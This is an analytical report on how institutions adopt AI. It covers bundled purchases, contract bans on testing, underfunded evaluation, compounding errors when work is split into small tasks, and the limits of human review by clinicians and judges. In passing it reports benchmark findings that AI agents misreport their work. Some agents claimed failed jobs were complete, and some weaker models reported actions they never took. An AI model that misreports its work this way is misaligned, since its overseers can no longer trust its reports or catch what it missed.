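Predictive AI often comes with the patient-record software that hospitals already use. A hospital that switches on such a model may not need to invite bids, negotiate a new contract or connect another system to its patient data. It can therefore skip the stages at which buyers normally ask for evidence.

Both versions of Epic's sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals before thorough outside testing, which fits the idea that bundling encourages early adoption. Epic's customers are also much more likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, but they tend to be larger, and larger hospitals adopt more technology anyway. Bundling probably changed many decisions to adopt, but surveys of hospitals cannot show how many.

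A few companies supply much of the AI used in finance. When British regulators asked firms in 2024 to name their outside suppliers, the top three accounted for 44% of the model suppliers named and 73% of the cloud suppliers. A bank that already keeps its data with a cloud company may find that company's models the easiest to approve. It is plausible, but only a guess, that this has led banks to buy AI earlier or with less testing. There is better reason to worry that, after adoption, a fault in one widely used model could affect many banks at once.

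### Testing bans and liability limits

Some suppliers try to stop customers from testing their products. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent US law school that agreed to become one of the first academic customers of a new generative AI platform. The license prohibited any "test or review" of the system. The school had experts on AI governance and a standing AI committee, yet it got the ban removed only through last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest the ban may have been standard wording that the company would have dropped for anyone who objected. If so, the customers most likely to accept such a ban are those who don't read the contract closely.

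Limits on suppliers' liability plausibly speed up adoption too, since suppliers would otherwise release products more slowly or charge more. Commercial software contracts commonly limit what a supplier owes for a failure, often to the fees paid over the previous year. Under such a limit, a hospital that pays $100,000 a year could recover at most $100,000 from the supplier for an error that cost it $2 million. The supplier then has less reason to find faults before the sale. The hospital has more reason to look for them, but often lacks the data and staff. There is no clear evidence that these limits changed any of the purchases described here.

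The Pentagon turned to other suppliers because Anthropic refused to drop its limits on how the military could use Claude. Hegseth's January strategy had already ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". A supplier that thinks its model is not ready for some military task can still say so, but it will struggle to get a contract that rules out that task.

### Copying other buyers

The law school also wanted to seem forward-looking, and the AI company wanted a well-known customer it could announce. Sociologists have long argued that organizations copy respected peers when they are unsure what works. Copying a peer can be sensible if the peer tested the product first. If the peer bought the product because it was cheap or bundled, its choice is almost no evidence of reliability, but the next buyer may still take it as a recommendation, and a third buyer then sees two customers and feels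 safer.

Imitation is hard to prove, because organizations that buy the same product at the same time may have received the same offer. The law school's story shows that reputation was a motive, but the school might have accepted anyway. Ho and colleagues also note that clients press law firms to use AI to cut costs, which would lead many firms to adopt it around the same time without copying each other.

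### Why there is too little evaluation

Even a careful buyer may not pay for a good test. Suppose a thorough evaluation of a sepsis model costs $200,000, and each of 50 hospitals would gain $20,000 from knowing the result. Together they would gain $1 million, five times the cost, but no hospital would spend $200,000 alone to gain $20,000. If all 50 shared the cost, each would pay $4,000. But each would do better if the others paid and published the result, so they may never agree to share the cost.

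The supplier could afford the test, since it sells to all 50 customers. It often has the most data too, and it can decide who else sees them. But a bad result would reduce its sales, so it has a reason to choose a favorable test or keep the result private. Customers may not control the output of a system they pay for. FEMA could not share its damage model's results with state and federal partners because it had not secured the rights when it signed the contract.

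Public agencies could fill this gap, but they rarely have the staff. Ho and colleagues report that fewer than five of the Treasury Department's more than 100,000 employees work full time on evaluation. In 2024, Homeland Security listed 26 AI uses that could affect people's rights, such as facial recognition and traveler screening, but its 2025 evaluation plan mentioned none of them.

A shared evaluation could help buyers rule out poor products, and each hospital could then spend less on checking how a good one performs on its own patients. Hospitals would still need those local tests, since a model can do much better at one hospital than at another, as Epic's first sepsis model did.

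### What could be done, and at what cost

The cheapest remedy is to record and share what buyers learn, as GAO recommended, which takes little more than staff time. This would have helped the VA teams working on suicide prevention, but it cannot produce new evidence.

Ho and colleagues want the law to require evaluation of an AI system for as long as an agency uses it. They argue that existing laws on government performance, evidence and purchasing already provide most of the authority needed. For example, an agency can demand a trial version of an unproven product before it commits, and can require the supplier to keep proof that the product meets the contract's standards. Under their proposal, the amount of evaluation would depend on the stakes. Every AI project would report yearly performance measures, more important ones would have continuous quality checks, and those with the highest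 stakes would have pilots or randomized trials.

Trials can overturn a favorable first impression and reveal results that a survey of users would miss. In a randomized trial in Colorado, staff who handled unemployment claims liked an AI tool that helped them gather facts, but it did not save time compared with the control group. The tool may have made work more consistent across reviewers, which the agency might value even without time savings.

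Agencies can also treat a legal duty to evaluate as paperwork. After Congress told agencies in 1993 to set goals and report on them, some chose goals they could easily meet. Homeland Security reported that a system that flags suspicious travelers and cargo was above target on every measure, including uptime and the value of drugs seized, but none of the measures covered accuracy or false alarms. A 2018 law required evaluation plans but provided no dedicated money, although a federal commission had recommended letting agencies set aside part of their program budgets for evaluation. The current AI testing rules come mostly from White House guidance, which the next president could withdraw.

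Ho and colleagues respond to the objection that evaluation slows innovation. They argue that evaluation makes suppliers compete on performance instead of marketing, which could help good products spread faster. This argument is persuasive for a product that many institutions will use for years, but less persuasive for a model that its supplier will replace in three months, unless evaluators can quickly repeat the test on the new version.

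They would also make contractual bans on testing unenforceable for AI systems that affect people's rights or safety. This would cost the government very little. Suppliers might fear that customers would publish unfair tests or expose trade secrets, but a contract could protect confidential details without banning tests.

Shared test sites would more directly address the problem of 50 hospitals each waiting for the others. The Department of Energy has opened pilot AI test sites at two national laboratories, and NIST has piloted a program that combines model tests, deliberate attempts to cause failures, and trials by ordinary users. This kind of testing takes a lot of work. NIST's pilot needed 70 testers and more than 1,500 expert assessments to cover seven applications, and testers and experts often disagreed about whether an application had broken its rules. Such programs also depend on political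 support. The second Trump administration closed a GSA office that had completed more than 120 evaluations for other agencies since 2015. Ho and colleagues suggest that foundations could instead pay for an independent evaluator, modeled on a nonprofit that has run trials of social programs since the 1970s.

Buyers could tie payment to measured results. This would give the supplier a reason to care about reliability after the sale, but only if the contract measured the right thing. If a hospital paid for every sepsis case a model caught, the supplier could earn more by lowering the alert threshold and flagging almost everyone. The contract would therefore also have to penalize false alarms, and count only warnings that came before a doctor suspected sepsis. An independent party would need to do the counting, and the supplier would probably charge more to cover the risk of a bad result.

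## How does dividing work into small tasks hide a system's weaknesses?

Institutions seldom buy AI to do an entire job. A hospital may buy one tool to draft notes and another to predict sepsis, and Maven's image models handle only one step in choosing a target. Dividing work this way, into smaller tasks that people can assign and test separately, is called task decomposition. It has advantages, but good test results for every part can lead an institution to overestimate how well the whole process works.

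### Why institutions divide work

An AI product for a narrow task is easier to buy because the buyer can state exactly what it has to do. "Find this patient's latest magnesium level" has one right answer, while "manage this patient's care" has no simple standard that a hospital could write into a contract. The narrow product is also easier to approve, since a mistake in one small task seems unlikely to do much harm by itself, and it costs less to test. Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents*, explain that developers often test AI agents one step at a time because such tests are cheap, repeatable and easy to verify.

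An institution can also save money by giving easy steps to a cheap model. *Planner-as-Router* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) reports that this cost 44% less than using an expensive model throughout. Accuracy fell from 29.0% to 26.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. These figures leave out one type of task on which every combination of models scored zero, usually because the first step failed.

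AI systems can score far higher on small tasks than on whole jobs. *MedUIGym* (2026) reports a best success rate of 87.0% on a benchmark whose tasks include looking up a magnesium level. On PhysicianBench, where every part of a clinical workflow has to succeed, the best rate was 3.0%. The workflows may also contain harder steps, so their length may not explain the whole difference.

### How errors multiply

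If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability pⁿ. A job with ten steps that are each 95% reliable would succeed about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A manager would see 95% reliability reported for every step, even though about four jobs in ten would fail. For the whole job to succeed 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

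Readers could easily mistake one step's score for the score of a whole process. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Ghomi, 2026) reports that in a 2025 pilot at three clinics, a medical automation company's software completed 97.08% of 8,728 runs, with one run per patient. But a run counted as complete once the software had created the first order in the patient's electronic record, so the figure does not cover later steps, such as follow-up orders.

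Morris and colleagues calculate that a process needing five such steps, with independent failures, would succeed about 86% of the time, and one needing ten steps about 74%. These figures are illustrations, because nobody measured the later steps. The average also hides a large difference between clinics. The success rate was 98.96% at a telemedicine practice but 88.90% at a clinic inside a large organization, where permission to place orders was more complicated. A ten-step process would succeed about 90% of the time at the first rate and 31% at the second.

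### When errors occur together

Failures at different steps are rarely independent. Suppose an office handles 100 jobs of ten steps each, and every step fails on five jobs. If the same five jobs fail at every step, 95 succeed, but if each failure falls on a different job, only 50 do. A buyer who sees a score of 95% for each step therefore knows only that the whole process works between 50% and 95% of the time.

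*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on simulated business software, with jobs such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a reading. The models succeeded on 93% of single tasks and 74% of chains of 20 tasks. Multiplying the success rates for single tasks, as if failures were independent, would have predicted only 41% for the chains. The difference arose partly because the grading did not recheck every earlier task in a chain, and partly because a model that managed the early tasks in a simulated system also tended to manage the later ones. The 74% excludes two simulated systems in which no model completed the full chain, and including them lowers the rate to 61%.

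Multiplying gave too pessimistic an estimate here, although a fall from 93% to 74% would still matter to a business. Errors that occur together also make checking less effective, because two models that misread a form in the same way won't catch each other's mistakes.

### Errors that nobody notices

The next step can process a wrong output as if it were correct. If a search tool gives a chatbot irrelevant documents, the chatbot may still write a fluent answer from them, and the mistake triggers no alert because both programs are running normally.

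In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) identified 23 kinds of failure across 150 incidents in systems with several components. Of these incidents, 97 came from open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 51% of the incidents, the system passed its routine health checks while producing wrong output. These silent failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 34% of incidents, one component's failure grew as it spread to others, and in 22% an output had the right format but the wrong meaning. Some incidents fell into more than one of these groups.

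At one company, a scheduled update changed how the software encoded its documents but not how it encoded users' questions. The search tool kept returning the usual number of documents, and the system wrote answers from irrelevant ones for nine days before a user complained.

The study covers only incidents with a documented cause that affected users or triggered an emergency call to staff. It therefore cannot show how often such systems fail, and it misses silent failures that nobody found. Paul and Nandy also built a six-part test system and deliberately introduced faults into it. Checks on the quality of what passed between components caught 73% of the silent failures. That is a good reason to monitor handoffs, although a hospital or bank could get quite different results.

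### Tests with clean inputs

Testers often give each part of a system correct input, but in real use each part receives whatever the previous one produced. Lei, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *DAComp*, scored the same kind of work both ways. AI agents built a series of data tables, many of which drew on earlier ones. When the testers supplied correct earlier tables and judged each new one separately, GPT-5 scored 61.98 out of 100. When a mistake in one table canceled the credit for every table that depended on it, the score fell to 30.79. The second method may be too strict, since a small early mistake doesn't necessarily ruin later tables, but the first gives credit for tables that would have contained wrong figures in practice.

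Improving a model's performance on single steps may also do little for its performance on whole tasks. Laskar and colleagues trained four small language models on customer-service work. The training raised the models' average success on the next step from 28.5% to 47.7% when they were given a correct record of the conversation so far. The researchers then had the models continue from their own earlier replies in 77 conversations that required software tools. The best model completed eight, and two of the four completed none. The test may have missed some successes because it accepted only tool commands that exactly matched the expected ones, and larger models might do better. Still, anyone who looked only at the next-step scores would have seen a major improvement.

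Stronger models seem more likely to get a whole task right when they get part of it right. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) looked at financial-modeling tasks in which a model had made a mistake. MiniMax M2.5 fixed at least one mistake in 47% of these tasks but got the final result right in 9%. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed at least one in 50% and got the final result right in 45%.

### Results for whole jobs

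*FinMaster* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) was an early attempt to test AI on financial work from start to finish. It used synthetic company records and 183 tasks in financial literacy, accounting, auditing and consulting. Accuracy fell from over 90% on basic tasks to 40% on complex ones, and from 58% on tasks that called for one financial measure to 37% on tasks that called for several. Jiang and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that carried over between steps, though the complex tasks may also have contained harder steps. The models tested, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

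Newer models do much better on the parts but still complete few whole jobs in some fields. *FrontierChallenge* (2026), a benchmark from the AI developer Apodex, tests them on 97 scientific jobs that require files such as data tables, working code and a report. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87.9 out of 100 for partial progress but fully completed only 20 jobs, which tied for the best result. One missed requirement counted as failure, so some failed jobs may have needed only a small correction. But a supervisor could not have relied on the models to point out what was missing. In 75.5% of failed runs with Claude Code, a program that lets models work with files, the model ended by claiming that the work was complete.

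*APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports that the best model met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks entirely right in all eight attempts. Models sometimes found a correct intermediate result but left it out of the final answer, so they would have passed a test of that step alone.

AI systems do some other whole jobs well. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that deal with patients, GPT-5.4 passed 98% of the checks on whether it had carried out health care workflows correctly, and several other leading models did about as well. Some weaker models reported completing actions they never took, which the testers caught by comparing the reports with a log of what each model had done.

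### The step missing from the list

People who divide a job into tasks are most likely to list the ones that are easiest to describe. They can easily leave out the work of finding out what a client actually wants.

*FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) included that step in its test. A simulated investor had a detailed trading strategy in mind but made only a vague request, and revealed the details when the AI agent asked about them. The agent then had to find its own market data and test the strategy on past prices without using information from the future. The table shows how many of 120 sessions with four coding agents met each requirement and all the earlier ones.

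| Requirement | Sessions remaining |
|---|---|
| The agent delivered the strategy the investor wanted | 25 |
| Its data stayed within the permitted dates | 15 |
| Its test used no information from the future | 14 |
| Its trades reproduced the returns it reported | 0 |

The agents asked about only 54% to 64% of the details the investor had left out, and got most of the others wrong. A benchmark that described the strategy in full would have removed the step at which 95 of the 120 sessions failed. Asking the client afterward would also have missed failures, because the simulated investor accepted the work in 23% of sessions, all of which failed an automatic check. An agent that could remember feedback from earlier attempts eventually learned all ten tasks, so they were not impossible.

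*MBABench-2.0* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI-built financial spreadsheets. When Claude and GPT models failed, 85% of the failures came from misreading the instructions or lacking professional judgment, and 13% from errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet. In one case, an agent's spreadsheet paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Among weaker models, misreading or poor judgment caused 52% of failures, and building or delivery errors caused 47%. As models improve at the construction tasks a buyer is likely to list, misreading and poor judgment account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

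### When advice settles the decision

An institution may accept a less reliable tool because it approves the tool only as an aid. Suppose a system sorts 1,000 cases by urgency and staff have time to read only the top 200. Its official role is to suggest an order, but in practice its ranking determines which 800 cases nobody reads. If 50 cases are urgent and the system puts 80% of them in the top 200, the other ten go unread, however careful the staff are.

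A test of the sorting system alone would not reveal this problem, because the outcome also depends on how many cases staff can read. If the institution later cuts staff, the tool will decide more cases even though the software has not changed. A tool's role can also grow by design, as Maven's did when it went from reviewing video to helping choose targets.

Whether people follow the formal limits on a tool's role must be tested separately from the tool's accuracy. Studies of how well COMPAS predicts rearrest, for example, cannot show whether Wisconsin's judges follow the rule that the score must not determine the sentence. To find out, researchers would have to compare the sentences judges give with and without the score.

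### How checking changes the calculation

Supporters of decomposition have a good reply to all this. Small steps are easier to check, and a check can stop an error before it spreads. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a formula for the reliability of a step after checking:

p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr.

Here c is the share of errors that the check catches, and r is the share of caught errors that are then repaired. The check wrongly flags a share f of the correct steps, and a share b of those false alarms leads to a "correction" that spoils good work. The first term is the good work that survives the check, and the second is the bad work that is repaired.

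Suppose each step is right 95% of the time, and a check catches 80% of the errors and repairs 90% of those it catches. Suppose it also wrongly flags 5% of the good steps, and 20% of those are then spoiled. With the check, each step is right 97.65% of the time, and ten steps in a row succeed about 79% of the time, up from 60%. But the same check would do harm if the steps were already more than about 98.6% reliable, because it would still spoil 1% of the good steps and would have few errors left to repair.

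Dastidar, whose company sells an AI business analyst called Leni, also measured a real check on a benchmark of 400 spreadsheet tasks. The check caught 8 of 40 errors and raised no false alarms on 357 correct spreadsheets. The system then repaired 6 of the 8 errors caught, so c = 0.2, r = 0.75 and f = 0. The table compares this check with the imaginary one above.

| Reliability of each step | Check | Reliability after the check | Success over ten steps |
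|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 95% | 60% |
| 95% | Imaginary | 97.65% | 79% |
| 95% | Leni's | 95.75% | 65% |
| 99% | None | 99% | 90% |
| 99% | Imaginary | 98.73% | 88% |

The row for Leni is only a rough guide, because Dastidar measured the check on whole spreadsheets rather than single steps, but it shows how much the benefit depends on catching errors. The checker's independence also seems to matter. When the model that had produced the spreadsheets checked its own work, the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. This comparison comes from single runs by a company testing its own product.

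Checks can also help with work that has to meet many requirements at once. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on AI agents, including one that tested plans for multi-day trips. GPT-4 often met individual requirements, but only 0.6% of its plans met all of them. Later systems that combined newer models with separate checking software reached about 65%.

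### A million steps without an error

The most impressive result from dividing work into small tasks comes from the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model. For every move, they collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. They threw out answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were more often wrong. The system got every move right.

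If there is only one competing wrong answer, the correct answer wins a race to be k votes ahead with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ).

Suppose each vote is right 99.9% of the time. With k = 3, about one move in a billion goes wrong, so a million moves have roughly a 99.9% chance of being error-free. Without voting, that chance would be practically zero.

Few jobs in a hospital or bank have steps that are this easy to check. The researchers supplied the strategy, and each call to the model included the exact position of every disk. Each move had one right answer under that strategy, so software could count votes by matching answers exactly. The team could also work out the right answers in advance and measure the error rate on a sample. The errors were close to independent, and in two runs on the same 10,000 sampled steps, the model got no step wrong in both runs. Meyerson and colleagues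 acknowledge that they tested the ability to carry out a plan, not to devise one, and that some important tasks may be hard to divide this way.

Voting lowers accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. If a model is right 40% of the time on a step and otherwise gives the same wrong answer, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes lowers its chance of being right to 23%. A bank could use voting to copy figures from a standard form, but using it to decide whether a borrower's unusual income will last would be much riskier.

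### When tests of small steps reveal weaknesses

Testing step by step can also uncover faults that a correct final answer hides, provided the testers examine the system's own work from start to finish. *ClinLens* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks with patient records, found 111 submissions with the right answer but an invalid method. Of the 1,010 outputs it put through a series of checks, 89.0% had usable files and the right patients, but only 5.8% also had the right episode of care, such as a particular hospital stay. Developers can then work on how the system selects episodes, a problem that a low final score would not have identified.

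*BigFinanceBench* (2026) grades each step of a financial analysis to find out whether an error came from the choice of source, the definition of a measure, an accounting adjustment or the arithmetic. Dividing work into steps hides weaknesses when testers instead give each step a correct input and report the scores separately. A buyer who receives a list of good scores should ask where each step's input came from.

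### What an end-to-end test needs

A test of a whole job should start as the real job does, with the vague requests, old records and missing permissions that staff encounter. Each step then has to work from the previous step's output, including any mistakes. *Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) also recommends testing how a system recovers from interruptions, because a system whose parts work well can still fail by ignoring an update or handing over incomplete information.

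The test also has to check what the recipient gets. In 77% of the failures on the 20-task chains that Wan and colleagues analyzed, the model put the software's records into the correct state but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Most of these failures came from two of the simulated systems, so a test with less variety could have missed them. Testers also need to repeat each job. Each of the 19 models completed between 85% and 92% of the benchmark's tasks at least once in five tries, but the share they completed correctly every time ranged from 42% to 86%.

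If the process includes people, the test must include them and their usual workload. The Swedish breast-screening trial did this by comparing two complete screening processes, including the radiologists. A simulation can reveal faults before such a trial, but it cannot measure whether patients do better.

To show with 95% confidence that a whole job succeeds at least 95% of the time, a tester needs 59 representative runs with no failures. Changing one component can break the process without setting off an alarm, so the institution should repeat the test after each significant update.

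## Does human review make up for unreliable AI?

An institution that cannot show its AI system is reliable can still defend using it by pointing to the person who checks its output. Officers approve the targets that Maven suggests, doctors sign the notes that AI scribes draft, and judges may disregard a risk score. If these reviewers catch most mistakes, the institution can use software that is less reliable than the work requires. But reviewers miss some mistakes and sometimes overrule correct answers, so institutions also need to measure how much protection review provides.

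### Why a human check permits early use

Laws often allow the use of an algorithm only if a person is involved in the decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and court rulings from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection law does for decisions with significant effects on a person. Another 14 stress that officials can depart from the algorithm's advice, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin relied on judges' discretion when they allowed risk scores at sentencing. Under such rules, an agency can often use a tool despite weak evidence that it is reliable, as long as an official makes the final decision.

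A human check is also easy to add, because an official usually does the job already, but catching errors is harder. The reviewer needs enough time to examine the case and information that did not come from the AI. Someone who reads only an AI summary of a document cannot notice what the summary left out. The reviewer also needs the skill to do the task unaided and the authority to reject the AI's answer without being punished. The institution needs a record of these rejections and their results, or it cannot know whether the check works.

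### When people and AI do better together

Researchers call it complementarity when a person and an AI system together outperform the better of the two working alone. This is a stricter standard than outperforming the person alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, measuring differences in standard deviations so that different tests could be compared. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below the better of the person or the AI working alone.

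Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents collect and analyze studies of generative AI, and found the same pattern. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Both analyses report averages, not how often complementarity occurs, and individual results varied widely.

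One experiment in the 2024 analysis shows how much human review depends on the reviewer's skill. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and identified birds in pictures, with help from AI systems that were equally accurate at both tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

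People working with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone on hotel reviews, but more accurate than it on birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. The wider results fit this explanation. Where people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone.

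Human review is most promising when the AI is weaker than the people checking it, as it may be in an early deployment. If the AI later becomes better than its reviewers, their review could start to lower accuracy. An institution might still keep human review so that someone can explain and answer for each decision.

People can also fail to use good advice from AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

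### Clinicians given wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own checks should have led them to reject it. Researchers usually test for it by planting errors in the output.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience reduced the effect of wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

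Training in AI does not prevent automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

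Doctors given the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap averaged 14 percentage points over six cases. If the three unaltered cases made no difference, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

Both experiments compared wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, so they don't show how much of the gap came from the harm of wrong advice and how much from losing the benefit of correct advice. The planted errors were also much more common than errors would be in a product worth buying. Reviewers who see fewer errors might do better overall, but they might also become less alert.

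Other recent studies disagree on how often clinicians follow incorrect AI advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. The same paper cites a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice.

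A randomized trial in real clinics also found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's output wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that an analysis could not reliably distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is reassuring about routine behavior, but the comparison could easily miss an occasional wrong statement that a doctor accepted.

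Reviewers can do better when they are shown how reliable the AI's advice is. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each answer, generated by three different language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

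Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors deferred more to AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. A hospital could ask doctors to record a diagnosis first, but this would take time, and the hospital may have bought the tool to save time.

### Judges given risk scores

Judges often reject an algorithm's advice. The best evidence comes from randomized trials of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in which the scores came with a recommendation to release the defendant or set cash bail.

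*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the first such trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. In early data on 1,891 cases, the judge released about 75% of defendants without cash bail, with or without the PSA. Providing the PSA also had little overall effect on missed court dates or new arrests.

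A second trial, in Utah, covered 9,855 cases. Judges there decided from paper files without a hearing (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*). The table combines the Utah results with those from Dane County (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*). It shows the share of all cases in which the decision differed from the PSA's recommendation. In the "PSA hidden" column, the judge did not see the recommendation.

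| Decision compared with the PSA | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, more lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Dane County, harsher | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Utah, more lenient | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Utah, harsher | 52.7% | 46.1% |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation moved decisions only slightly toward it. In Utah, when the PSA recommended release, judges still set cash bail about 72% of the time if they saw the recommendation, compared with 80% if they did not. Decisions in Dane County were usually more lenient than the PSA recommended, while those in Utah were much harsher.

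In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the PSA did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following the PSA automatically would have been worse, because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would not have committed a crime if released. The judge made up for some of the tool's errors by rejecting some of its recommendations, but the court would have done about as well without the tool.

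In another city, judges' refusals to follow the algorithm made decisions worse on average. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a different risk score in a large mid-Atlantic city. Judges rejected 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of recommendations to detain. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done while releasing the same share of defendants, and that nearly 70% chose their exceptions no better than chance. On average, judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

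The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They seem to have made better use of facts the algorithm lacked, and in a survey they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money. The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. Extra information is therefore not enough if the reviewer cannot tell which of it matters.

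Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review this research in *Man and Machine* and conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, with little sign of over-reliance. In one study they cite, the scores' influence faded over time.

A recommendation can change a judge's incentives by making one answer much safer to give, even when the judge has full legal authority to refuse it. Albright found that recommendations for leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges would face less blame for a mistake. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that this happened even when the risk prediction stayed the same. Elections may also matter. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking reelection followed advice to detain more often just before the vote, with little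 change in defendants' later misconduct.

The type of task may explain part of the difference between clinicians and judges. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova observe in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that most evidence of over-reliance comes from tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosis. Studies of people who ignore algorithms mostly concern predictions of future behavior, where even a good algorithm is often visibly wrong.

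### How many items a person can check

Even a skilled reviewer can check only so much. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one person working without pause would have about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 items, or 17 seconds for each of 5,000. More generally,

time per item = reviewers × working time per reviewer / number of items.

The table assumes eight-hour shifts with no breaks.

| Reviewers | Time per item, 1,000 a day | Time per item, 5,000 a day |
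|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 10 | 4.8 minutes | 58 seconds |
| 50 | 24 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

If a proper check takes ten minutes, 1,000 items a day require 21 reviewers and 5,000 require 105. Having two people check each item independently would roughly double those numbers. An institution that buys faster software without hiring more reviewers reduces the time available for each check, even if its rules stay the same.

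The two volumes match the reported number of targets Maven could process each day before and after it included language models. The calculation illustrates a limit rather than describing an actual unit, because the number of people who check Maven's output is not public. But haste is a real concern. GZERO Media recounts Manson's description of an Army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

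Reviewers can save time by checking only the items on which the AI is least confident. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online. The model alone answered 68.9% of questions correctly, and sending uncertain ones to people raised this to only 69.3%. The model was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of all questions, so even a perfect way of choosing between their answers would have reached about 78%. Specialists working in their own field might add more than these participants did.

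### Green's objection and the evidence against it

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Most research suggests that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. For example, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. The rules therefore provide less protection than intended. They also make a flawed tool look acceptable, which lets an agency adopt it without fixing the flaws, and they shift the blame for errors to junior staff.

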